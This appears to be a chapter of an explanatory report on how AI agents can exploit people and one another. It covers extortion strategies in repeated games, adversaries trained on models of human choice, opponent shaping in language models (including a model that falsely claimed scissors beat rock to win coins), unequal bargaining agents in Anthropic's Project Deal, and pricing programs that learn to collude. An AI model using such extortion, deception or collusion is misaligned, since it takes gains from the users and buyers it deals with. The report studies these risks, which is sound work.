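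## Machine strategies that exploit a human partner

A machine that deals with the same person many times can exploit them through how it responds to their choices. It does not have to persuade them, as a chatbot recommending a bad choice does. It can cooperate just often enough to keep the person cooperating while it keeps most of the gains. People also take advantage of machines that always cooperate.

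### A rule that enforces an unequal split

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a simple strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can force a partner to accept an unfair share, which theorists had long assumed was impossible. A player who looks only at the last round can fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the partner does. In an extortionate strategy, the player's gain above the mutual-defection payoff is a fixed multiple of the partner's.

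With the standard payoffs, a machine that sets this multiple at 3 can use the probabilities in the second column below. The third column compares each probability with the machine's last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

| Last round | Chance that the machine cooperates next | Change from its last move | Machine's payoff minus 1 | Partner's payoff minus 1 | Machine's gain minus three times the partner's |
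|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 | −0.2 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Only the machine cooperated | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 3 | −10 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 0.3 | +0.3 | 3 | −1 | +6 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every number in the last column is 20 times the number in the third. Over a long game, the changes in the third column must average zero, because the machine's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. The last column must then average zero too, so the machine's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as the partner's does, whatever strategy the partner uses.

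The partner can still choose how much both earn. If the partner always cooperates, the machine cooperates in 60 per cent of rounds and earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4, while the partner earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

| Partner cooperates | Machine cooperates | Machine's payoff | Partner's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| In half of rounds, at random | 30% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
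| Always | 60% | 3.4 | 1.8 | 5.2 |

Cooperating with this machine therefore raises a learner's long-run payoff, so a learner that follows its own reward drifts towards full cooperation, and the machine gets most of the gain. The simple learners described earlier drifted towards defection because cooperating always lowered their own payoff. In a simulation with a multiple of 5, Press and Dyson found that an adapting partner ended up cooperating fully every time, though they did not prove that this always happens.

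Reciprocity does not protect the human partner, because a tit-for-tat player earns the same as its partner in the long run, and the only equal score possible against this machine is 1 point each. Press and Dyson also proved that a partner with a longer memory gains no advantage.

The partner's remaining option is to refuse, which lowers the partner's score by 0.8 points a round and the machine's by 2.4. Refusing makes sense only if the machine, or whoever runs it, might respond by taking less. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and will not revise it, refusing achieves nothing. Software can commit to a fixed strategy more easily than a person can.

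### People who refuse to give in

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested these strategies on 60 first-year biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs, earning 50, 30, 10 or 0 euro cents a round. The researchers did not tell students whether they faced a person or a program, or how long the game would last.

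Two programs were extortionate. The other two were generous, meaning that when cooperation broke down, the program's payoff fell further below the mutual-cooperation payoff than its partner's did. In the strong versions, the ratio was three to one, as in the example above.

| Program | Students | Program's earnings per round | Student's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 19.2 cents | about 13 cents |
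| Mild extortion | 14 | 20.8 cents | less than the program |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 23.5 cents | more than the program |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 23.7 cents | about 28 cents |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones. A strongly extortionate program would have earned about 37 cents a round if students had always cooperated. Instead, students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds with the extortionate programs and 67.7 per cent with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those playing generous programs.

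Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated ten percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues describe this refusal to cooperate as costly punishment and attribute it largely to a concern for fairness. More than half of the students said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions.

Simple reciprocity could explain much of the same behaviour. Students cooperated 81.1 per cent of the time after their partner cooperated and 22.0 per cent of the time after it defected. The extortionate programs opened by defecting and never cooperated after mutual defection. Two players who copy each other would get stuck in mutual defection even if neither noticed any unfairness, so the experiment cannot show how much of the resistance was deliberate.

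### Longer games against a known machine

Sixty rounds may also be too few for a person to learn that a partner who often defects still rewards cooperation. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), 256 students played against the strong versions of the same programs, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some games lasted 60 rounds and others 500, and some students knew that their partner was a computer.

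The extortionate program earned more than the generous one, 2.94 points a round compared with 2.26, only when the game was long and students knew they were playing a computer. In those games, students facing extortion cooperated in 56 per cent of the first 100 rounds and 76 per cent of the last 100. The linear relation between the two players' scores implies that these students earned about 1.65 points a round, while those facing the generous program earned about 2.75. In short games where students knew they were playing a computer, the two programs earned about the same. The generous program earned more whenever students did not know what they were playing.

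Telling people that their partner is a machine may weaken one of their defences against exploitation. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. Someone who assumes that a program's behaviour is fixed also has no reason to punish it, since punishment would not change what it does.

### An adversary trained on a model of people

Extortion of this kind works only after the person has learned that giving in is to their advantage, but a machine that can already predict people's choices does not have to wait for them to learn this. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built such machines in three stages. First, they trained a small neural network on records of people's choices until it could predict what a person would do next. They then trained an adversary by trial and error against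 this network, because practising on people would have been too slow. Finally, the adversary played new people, using the network to track each person's choices and predict the next one.

In the multi-round trust game, a person receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and decides how much to invest. The experimenter triples the investment and gives it to the machine, which returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of it. Each invested unit adds 2 units to the pair's total, so the total is highest when the person invests everything.

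The researchers fitted their model to data from 232 people who received random repayments. These people generally invested more after a larger repayment. The researchers then used the same model to train two adversaries with different rewards.

| | Trained for its own earnings | Trained for equal earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | What it keeps in each round | A penalty at the end for any gap between the players' totals |
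| People it played | 209 | 155 |
| Early rounds | Large repayments, up to 75% even when the investment is very small | Large repayments when the investment is small |
| Later rounds | Sharply lower repayments, and nothing in the last round | Repayments that depend on the investment |
| Result | Earned significantly more than the other adversary | Left a significantly smaller gap between the players |

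Both adversaries need the person to invest. If the person invests 10 of their 20 units, the machine receives 30 and can return 10, leaving each with 20. If the person invests all 20, the machine receives 60 and can return half, leaving each with 30. If the person invests less than 5, they keep more than the machine receives, and any repayment would widen the gap. An adversary that aims for equality therefore also has to win the person's trust.

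Either machine could make large repayments in the opening rounds. The two machines differ mainly in what they do once the person trusts them, which a short test would not show. A test with simulated users who never change their behaviour would not show it either, because the selfish machine would gain nothing by building trust.

Another of the experiments shows that an adversary may need little control to steer people's choices. People chose repeatedly between two squares, and the adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so counting the rewards would reveal no difference between them. It still got 157 people to choose the square it was targeting 70 per cent of the time. In simulations, it assigned the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square.

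The adversary's success depended on a good model of its target. An adversary trained against a simple learning algorithm would have brought simulated people only to 58 per cent. Better models of people may therefore make better adversaries, and AI can now help build such models. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves programs, to produce readable models of how individual people play repeated games.

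### Learning how a partner learns

Dezfouli and colleagues finished training their adversaries before testing them on people. In opponent shaping, an agent learns in a way that accounts for how its partner will learn.

Let *V*(*x*, *y*) be an agent's expected payoff when it uses strategy *x* and its partner uses *y*. An ordinary learner adjusts *x* as if *y* were fixed. LOLA (Foerster and colleagues, 2018), the best-known shaping method, adjusts *x* to increase *V*(*x*, *y* + Δ*y*), where Δ*y* is the partner's next learning step. That step depends on *x*, because the partner learns from how the agent treats it. The agent can therefore accept a lower payoff now if this moves the partner towards choices that raise the agent's payoff later. Two LOLA agents can learn tit-for-tat by playing each other.

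LOLA has to know the partner's learning rule and looks only one step ahead. A later method, M-FOS, treats a series of games as one long game in which the partner learns between games. The agent learns by trial and error what earns the most over the whole series. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), agents trained this way rediscovered Press and Dyson's extortion without prompting.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted opponent shaping to language models. They trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The ordinary learner updated after every 20-round game, while the shaper updated only after every five games, so it could learn from how its partner changed.

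Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, with 1 point each. When one player was a shaper, it earned 3.96 points a round and its partner earned 0.10. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply at first, then held it steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing.

This is harsher than Press and Dyson's extortion, which could earn at most 3.67 points with these payoffs because it has to leave the partner some reason to cooperate. The partner here could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point by always defecting, but it kept cooperating, perhaps because it had almost stopped trying defection. People are less likely to get stuck like this, so the result is stronger evidence of a danger to learning agents than to their users.

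Most chatbots do not retrain between conversations, but they do adapt within one. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that this kind of adaptation was enough to make an agent vulnerable to extortion. They trained a small model to infer its partner's strategy during a 100-round game and respond to it, then froze the model's weights. A new agent trained against the frozen model learned to extort it. When two agents trained to extort played each other and kept learning, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

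### Exploitation through ordinary conversation

An agent that can talk has more ways to exploit a partner than one that can only choose between two moves. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that was held fixed. The two models repeatedly divided coins after each was given a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin was worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other, and the players could talk before proposing how to divide the coins.

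After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to reason only briefly. The smaller model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the larger model went along with this. The smaller model had been trained only to increase its own reward against a partner with predictable reactions, not to deceive.

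*Profit is the Red Team* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four economic games. An opponent optimised for profit mainly used ordinary negotiating tactics, such as urgency, appeals to procedure and plausible constraints, rather than the disguised instructions that security filters screen for. Some of its targets accepted losses they could easily have avoided.

Shaping methods can also produce agents that better defend themselves against exploitation. Piche and colleagues used one to train agents that cooperated with one another and retaliated against greedy partners. A new learner trained against these agents found that cooperating was its best response. But two of the eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and the agents took some advantage of partners who always cooperated, earning about 45 points in the coin game to the partners' 37.

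Shaping has been hard to use in practice partly because an agent needed information about its partner that it would rarely have outside a laboratory. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a learning rule that, once deployed, uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. It had the best average score in a tournament against established methods, including some that had access to their opponents' strategies. The tournament used small games between simple agents, so it is still unclear whether the rule would work on people.

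### From games to products

None of these studies had real people interact for weeks with a language model trained to shape its partner's behavior. The danger is greatest for a product that people use for a long time and cannot easily leave, and that earns more when they behave in a certain way.

Extortion needed hundreds of rounds, which a companion or shopping assistant used daily could reach within months. The trust-game adversary needed only ten because it had already learned from other people. A company with millions of users has far more data than Dezfouli and colleagues had, so its machine could be ready to exploit a new customer from the first day.

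The machine also needs a way to reward the user. Press and Dyson showed that a player can hold its partner's average payoff at any level between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. With the standard payoffs, a machine that cooperates with probabilities 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, in the order of the first table, gives its partner an average of 2 points a round whatever the partner does. By slowly switching between such settings, the machine could reward any pattern of behaviour. A shopping assistant that controls discounts would have a similar power, and if its developer trained it to increase purchases, it could learn to use that power without anyone intending it to.

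Whether single-agent safety work would detect a machine exploiting its human partner depends on whom the machine acts for. If it acts for the user, exploiting the user is misalignment in the ordinary sense, and a long enough test with realistic users could reveal it. If it acts for a seller, the seller may want it to exploit customers, in which case the more exploitative machine would score higher on a test of loyalty to the seller.

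A person's ability to leave limits how much a machine can take. In the worked example, a person who gives in gets 1.8 points a round. If another service offers 2 points and the person loses nothing by switching, they will leave unless the machine offers at least as much. The highest multiple the machine can then enforce is about 2.3 instead of 3, which gives it 3.33 points and the person 2. If the person would lose something by switching, the machine can take more again.

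An experiment among people, reported in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, suggests that unequal power to leave a partner encourages extortion. In one version, some players could replace their partners, and 13 of these 29 players behaved as extortioners. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents a round and their partners earned 16.1, compared with 22.1 for both the other players and their partners. The players chose their own strategies, so differences between the people may explain part of the gap.

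### How far human resistance can help

Spiteful refusal protects people only if someone responds to it. In the worked example, each user who refuses loses 0.8 points a round, but one refusal among millions will hardly affect the company's revenue. If enough users refuse, the company may retrain the machine to take less, which benefits all users, including those who gave in. Refusing is therefore a contribution to a public good, and users face a social dilemma of their own over whether to refuse.

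*Outlearning extortioners* (2023) proposes "unbending" strategies, which make fairness the better choice for an extortioner that adapts. Against a program that never changes, these strategies have the same problem as any other refusal to give in to extortion. Rewarding an extortioner for winning can also make it less likely to back down. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), people who extorted their partners did not back down when the partners resisted, although extortion was profitable only because of a €10 bonus. A developer who selected agents for beating their counterparts, rather than for their own earnings, would create a similar incentive.

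*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort one another but succeed only in games where extortion is part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down.

The experiments with machines also involved very little money. A person who invested nothing in the trust game would have earned $2 from it, while one who invested everything and received half back each time would have earned $3. People may protect their savings more carefully, though they may pay little attention to each of the many small choices they make in an app. The games were much simpler than real dealings, where people can complain, read reviews, ask a friend or use another AI system to check an offer.

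The technique is not harmful in itself. The shaper of Garcia Segura and colleagues also led its partner to the better outcome in the Stag Hunt, where both earned 3.96 points instead of 1.30. The fair adversary in the trust game used the same model of human choice as the selfish one and also steered people towards larger investments, but its reward led it to share the gains. A rule against predicting how users will respond would ban both the fair and the selfish adversary. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to know what each was trained to maximise and to keep observing how it treats people after they begin to trust it.

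## Unequal bargaining agents in Anthropic's Project Deal

An agent can leave its partner worse off without any strategy for exploiting the partner's responses. Being slightly better at ordinary haggling may be enough. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded employees' belongings. Some agents ran on a stronger model than others.

### A market run by agents

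Claude interviewed 69 volunteers from Anthropic's San Francisco office, each for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions. Each person had $100 to spend, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what their agent had bought and sold.

The agents advertised and haggled in ordinary language on the company's messaging system, which gave them turns at random. They could not consult their users or ask them to approve a deal.

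Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know that the models varied, and they learned which market was real only after completing a survey about all four.

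The real market used only Opus. Its agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then met to exchange the goods. Of those asked, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

### What the stronger model was worth

The table shows Anthropic's estimates of the difference between having Opus and having Haiku as an agent. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

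| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per user | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so each price difference was about a fifth of a typical sale. In the real market, people averaged 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so a user with Opus would end up about $14 better off than one with Haiku, before counting any extra deals. In the most striking case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

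The price estimates are less reliable than the estimate for the number of deals because, although Anthropic assigned the models at random, the agents chose which deals to make. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers and sellers who would accept low prices, the price estimates may overstate their skill at haggling.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher, and the $6 difference almost disappeared once Anthropic controlled for asking price. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. People chose their own instructions, though, so those who wanted an aggressive agent may have differed in other ways.

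Experiments that varied the instructions had mixed results. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices, and the researchers re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. But in a competition at MIT, people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents, which took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents did better. Careful instructions may therefore help, even if telling an agent to "negotiate hard" does not.

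### A disadvantage that users did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also ranked the four markets by what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 their Haiku result.

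Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They had a better chance of noticing than most users would, because they saw the results of all four markets. A real user sees only their own agent's price, which looks like a success if the item sold.

The evidence is weaker than the near-identical ratings suggest. If the two ends of the fairness scale stood for buyer and seller, an Opus agent's good sales and good purchases would shift the average in opposite directions and cancel out. The ranking also comes from a small sample. Opus was preferred by 17 of 28 people, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 41 to 78 per cent. Even if the true rate were 70 per cent, a sample this size would produce a significant result only about half the time.

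People may also have noticed the prices but cared more about the goods. Someone who got a book they wanted may not mind having paid $2.45 too much for it. In that case, the disadvantage was real but small compared with the benefit of trading.

Letting users approve each deal might not help much. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked on a statistical problem with an AI agent that the researchers had randomly set to favour one option. The analysts chose that option 86 per cent of the time. If experts defer this much in their own field, a casual seller is unlikely to overrule an agent about the price of a used bike.

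Ordinary safety testing would not reveal the disadvantage either, because a Haiku agent that sells a bike for $38 has followed its instructions and served its user honestly. The seller's loss appears only when the price is compared with what another agent would have got. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that paid $900 for an iPhone when its user had hoped to spend $500, and a test of that agent alone could catch the overspending.

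### Gains, transfers and losses

A worse price for one user is not necessarily a loss to society. Suppose an item is worth $10 to its owner and $16 to a buyer. Selling it creates a total gain of $6, whatever the price. At $13, each side gains $3. If a better agent gets the seller $15 instead, $2 of the gain moves from the buyer to the seller. If the agents fail to agree, both sides lose their share of the $6.

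The price differences in Project Deal are transfers of this kind. The extra deals that Opus agents made are harder to classify, because an Opus agent might have found a trade that would not otherwise have happened, or taken one that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made.

The published totals suggest that it was mostly the latter. The four markets closed 782 deals, with 186 in the real market and an average of 199 in the other three. Unless the second all-Opus market closed more than 224 deals, the mixed markets closed at least as many on average as the real one. The totals therefore show no sign that weaker agents reduced the amount of trade. Weaker agents may still have reduced its value, since a deal creates a gain only if the item goes to someone who wants it more. Even in an all-Opus market, one agent bought its user the same model of snowboard the user already owned.

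A larger study makes it possible to separate transfers from lost deals. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Yale, had five models bargain over items from Craigslist and Amazon. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which made 25 pairings. Each pairing bargained over the same 600 items, making 15,000 negotiations in total.

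Each agent knew only its own limit, which was the most the buyer could pay or the least the seller could accept. The seller named a price first, and the two then had up to ten rounds to agree. The table covers the 400 items for which the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so a sale could benefit both.

| Model | Share of the gain as buyer | Share of the gain as seller | Deals closed as buyer | Deals closed as seller |
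|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | about 94% | about 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86.4% | 94.9% |

Suppose each item offers a gain of $10 for the buyer and seller to split. After allowing for failed negotiations, a buyer can expect $4.63 with o3 as their agent and $2.10 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the $2.53 difference, $1.37 goes to the seller and $1.16 is lost because more negotiations fail. A weak agent can clearly hurt both sides, although the actual loss from failed deals is probably smaller, because Flash failed more often on cheaper items, where there was less to gain.

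Flash conceded quickly as a buyer but still closed the fewest deals. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, then came down fast enough to close nearly all its sales. Hard bargaining therefore did not always reduce the number of deals. In another part of the study, though, Bergemann and colleagues trained smaller models on examples of negotiation, and the models roughly doubled their share of the gain but closed fewer deals.

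Strong agents also caused sales that reduced total welfare. For the other 200 items, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so the buyer valued the item less than the seller did and the right outcome was no sale. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 agreed to sell below its own limit in 11.5 per cent of these cases.

The models in this tournament date from 2025. Newer ones seem to waste less, but they still divide the gains unequally. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max in simulated supply-chain bargaining. Joint losses ranged from 1.25 to 4.88 percentage points, while the division of profit was very uneven and depended on which models faced each other.

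Better information did not reliably help agents either. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), five models closed at least 97.5 per cent of deals, but the agent that knew more about the item usually got the smaller share. A user who pays for a better-informed agent could get a worse price.

### When both sides pay for a better agent

Unequal agents create a social dilemma when users can buy better agents but the advantage cancels out if both sides do. In the earlier example, an item is worth $10 to its owner and $16 to the buyer. With basic agents on both sides, the price is $13 and each side gains $3. If a better agent costs $2 and can capture the whole $6 against a basic agent, its user nets $4 and the other side gets nothing. If both sides buy one, the price returns to $13 and each side nets $3 − $2 = $1.

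| | Buyer keeps the basic agent | Buyer pays for a better agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller keeps the basic agent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Seller pays for a better agent** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are the standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, so both sides upgrade and end up with $1 instead of $3. More generally, if a better agent costs *f* and moves an amount *t* from the other side to its own, upgrading is profitable whenever *f* is less than *t*. If both sides upgrade, the transfers cancel and each side loses *f*. Cobben and colleagues, who tested models on high-stakes stories, also treat capability races as Prisoner's Dilemmas.

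The example assumes that better agents only move money from one side to the other. If having two better agents also adds *g* to each side's gain, by finding better matches or saving deals that would otherwise fail, the race harms them only when *f* is greater than *g*. Some improvements, such as understanding users better, mainly increase *g*. In Project Swap, a five-minute chat let an agent predict which of two books its user would prefer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their users. Paying for an agent that understands its user better could therefore benefit both sides, whereas better haggling mostly benefits one side at the other's expense.

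In Project Deal, an Opus seller raised the price by an estimated $2.68, and an Opus buyer lowered it by an estimated $2.45. If these effects add up, moving both sides from Haiku to Opus would raise the price by only 23 cents, so the two advantages would nearly cancel. Anthropic could not check this assumption directly because no market had only Haiku agents.

In the tournament, the buyer got 48.5 per cent of the gain when both sides used DeepSeek-V3 and 32.3 per cent when both used o3. A person who buys as often as they sell would get half on average in either case, but someone who only buys would lose from a general move to o3, even if it were free. That buyer would still have reason to upgrade, because a buyer using Flash got only 11.6 per cent against an o3 seller.

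Society loses only the part of the fee that covers the computing and labour behind the better agent. The rest is a transfer from users to the company that supplies the agents. A company that sells to both sides therefore profits from the race and has little reason to discourage it.

Project Deal cannot show whether such a race would happen. The participants did not choose or pay for their models, and all were volunteers from one company, trading cheap belongings with colleagues. People who work together may set friendlier terms than strangers, and employees of an AI company may trust agents more than most people do. In a deal over a house or a year's supplies, users would have more to gain from a better agent and more reason to check its work.

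If people do not notice that they are losing, they also have less reason to upgrade. That would slow the race, but people with weaker agents would keep losing money to people with stronger ones. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, warn that access to stronger models could reinforce economic disparities in this way. The size of the effect varies between markets. In their simulated retail sales, buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2 per cent more, according to Stanford HAI.

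Telling users how their agents compare would reveal the disadvantage, but could also start the race. A marketplace could avoid both problems by giving everyone the same agent or using rules that leave less to haggle over. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a fair way to allocate resources among agents. An agreement to bargain less hard is riskier, because sellers' agents can cooperate only with one another, at buyers' expense.

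### When people bargain with an agent themselves

People without an agent may have to bargain with someone else's, which would be a capable opponent. *PieArena* (2026) found that the best agents negotiated about as well as students at an elite business school. People may also treat an agent differently from a human opponent.

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) studied this in a laboratory in Osaka. Two players divided 100 points. The first made an offer, the second could reject it and make a counteroffer, and the first could reject that and make a final offer. If the second player rejected the final offer, both got nothing.

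Each delay reduced the first player's points to 60 per cent of their value and the second player's to 40 per cent. An equal split gave each player 50 points if they agreed at once, but gave the first player 30 and the second 20 if they agreed one stage later, so half of the total was lost.

If both players cared only about their own points, the first would offer 16 and the second would accept. This follows from working backwards from the final stage. There, the first player could keep all 100 points, worth 36 after two delays. One stage earlier, the second player would have to offer 60 points to match that, keeping 40, worth 16 to them after one delay.

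Participants played ten rounds, with new pairings and roles each time, and were paid 40 yen for each point they earned in one randomly chosen round. Some played other people, and others played an agent based on GPT. A third group played an agent whose earnings could affect another participant's payment.

People offered more to a human than to the agent, and giving the agent a human beneficiary did not significantly raise their offers. But it made them more willing to accept unfair offers from the agent. The two sides also agreed sooner and lost less of the total to delay, partly because people accepted worse terms for themselves.

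These results help fill a gap left by Karpus and colleagues, whose machines mostly didn't earn money for any particular person. They suggest that users who send an agent to bargain with a person may get a lower offer than if they bargained themselves, even if the other side knows that someone benefits from the agent's earnings. Fu and colleagues think having a human beneficiary did little to raise offers because making the first offer was such a strong advantage, especially against the agent. A beneficiary might matter more in a bargain where neither side has that advantage.

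Other studies reviewed by Fu and colleagues suggest that people sometimes give way to machines. In experiments by Chen and Huang (2026), retailers who bargained with language-model suppliers mostly did about as well as with human ones. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and could exchange only formal offers, the models secured higher prices. Shen and Jin (2024) found that people adjusted their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was strongest among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds, who may also be the least able to pay for a good agent.

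## AI sellers that fix prices at buyers' expense

The agents in Project Deal bargained for opposite sides, so a better price for one user meant a worse price for another. Agents that sell similar goods can also earn more if they stop competing and all charge a high price. They then escape their own social dilemma, but their customers pay more.

### When cooperation does the harm

Suppose two sellers with the standard payoffs each choose a high or a low price. A seller cooperates by keeping its price high and defects by undercutting the other. Buyers get 8 points when both prices are low, 5 when only one is low, and 2 when both are high.

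| Prices | Sellers' payoffs | Sellers' total | Buyers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 1, 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| One high, one low | 0, 4 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Both high | 3, 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

When sellers move from low prices to high ones, they gain 4 points and buyers lose 6. Nobody gets the other 2 points, because at the higher price some people go without a product that they value more than it costs to make.

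Two sellers that both keep prices high are cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Hammond and colleagues class this kind of cooperation as collusion. Societies usually want sellers to compete instead, and competition law exists partly to make them do so. A researcher who counted only the sellers' payoffs would miss the harm to buyers and record the high prices as a success.

Reciprocity protects high prices just as it protects other kinds of cooperation. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 4 points instead of 3. If the rival responds with one round of low prices, the first seller earns 1 point in that round instead of 3, for a total of 5 rather than the 6 it would have earned by keeping its price high. Even a one-round price war makes undercutting unprofitable, as long as the chance of another round is above one half.

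### How pricing programs learn to punish price cuts

Two programs can learn to fix prices without making any agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two pricing programs compete in a simulated market, with 1,000 runs for each setting. Each program chose among 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price (the equilibrium of a single round) to just above the monopoly price (what one owner of both businesses would charge). The programs had access only to the prices both had charged in the previous period. They had no instructions to collude and no way to exchange messages.

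Each program used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. It kept a table with a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every price *a* in every situation *s*. With 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 possible new ones, the table had 3,375 entries. Each entry estimated the profit that a price would bring now and later. After every period, the program corrected the entry that it had just used:

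new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × (profit + δ × highest *Q* in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much profit in the next period is worth compared with profit now. Because of the last term, the entry for a price cut comes to include the profit lost in the price war that follows.

With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, keeping the price high earns 3 points in every period, which is worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30. If the rival answers any cut with one round of low prices, cutting once is worth 4 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.2. When the table entries get close to these values, the program stops cutting its price.

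Both programs choose prices at random early on and experiment less as time passes. Each one therefore repeatedly cuts its price by chance and learns how its rival responds. These random cuts also explain why the price wars end. If both programs punished a cut forever, the first random cut would keep both prices low, so the programs do better if they learn to raise prices again. Calvano and colleagues used simulations because they thought the process was too complicated for a mathematical proof.

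The programs' profits ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. High prices alone do not prove collusion, since a program that had learned badly might also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until the programs' pricing had stabilised, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and observed how the other responded.

When one program was forced to cut its price, the other cut its price too. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods, and in more than 95 per cent of cases the program forced to cut lost money by it. When both programs had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut to about 1.54, however large the first cut had been. After small cuts, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. This further drop makes sense as punishment, but not as a drift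 back to the old prices.

Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish rivals, and they learned to charge close to the competitive price. This matches the simple, memoryless learners described earlier, which always drifted towards defection. Short-sighted programs also competed. With δ at 0.35, profits were only 16 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and rounding to the 15 available prices could account for most of that.

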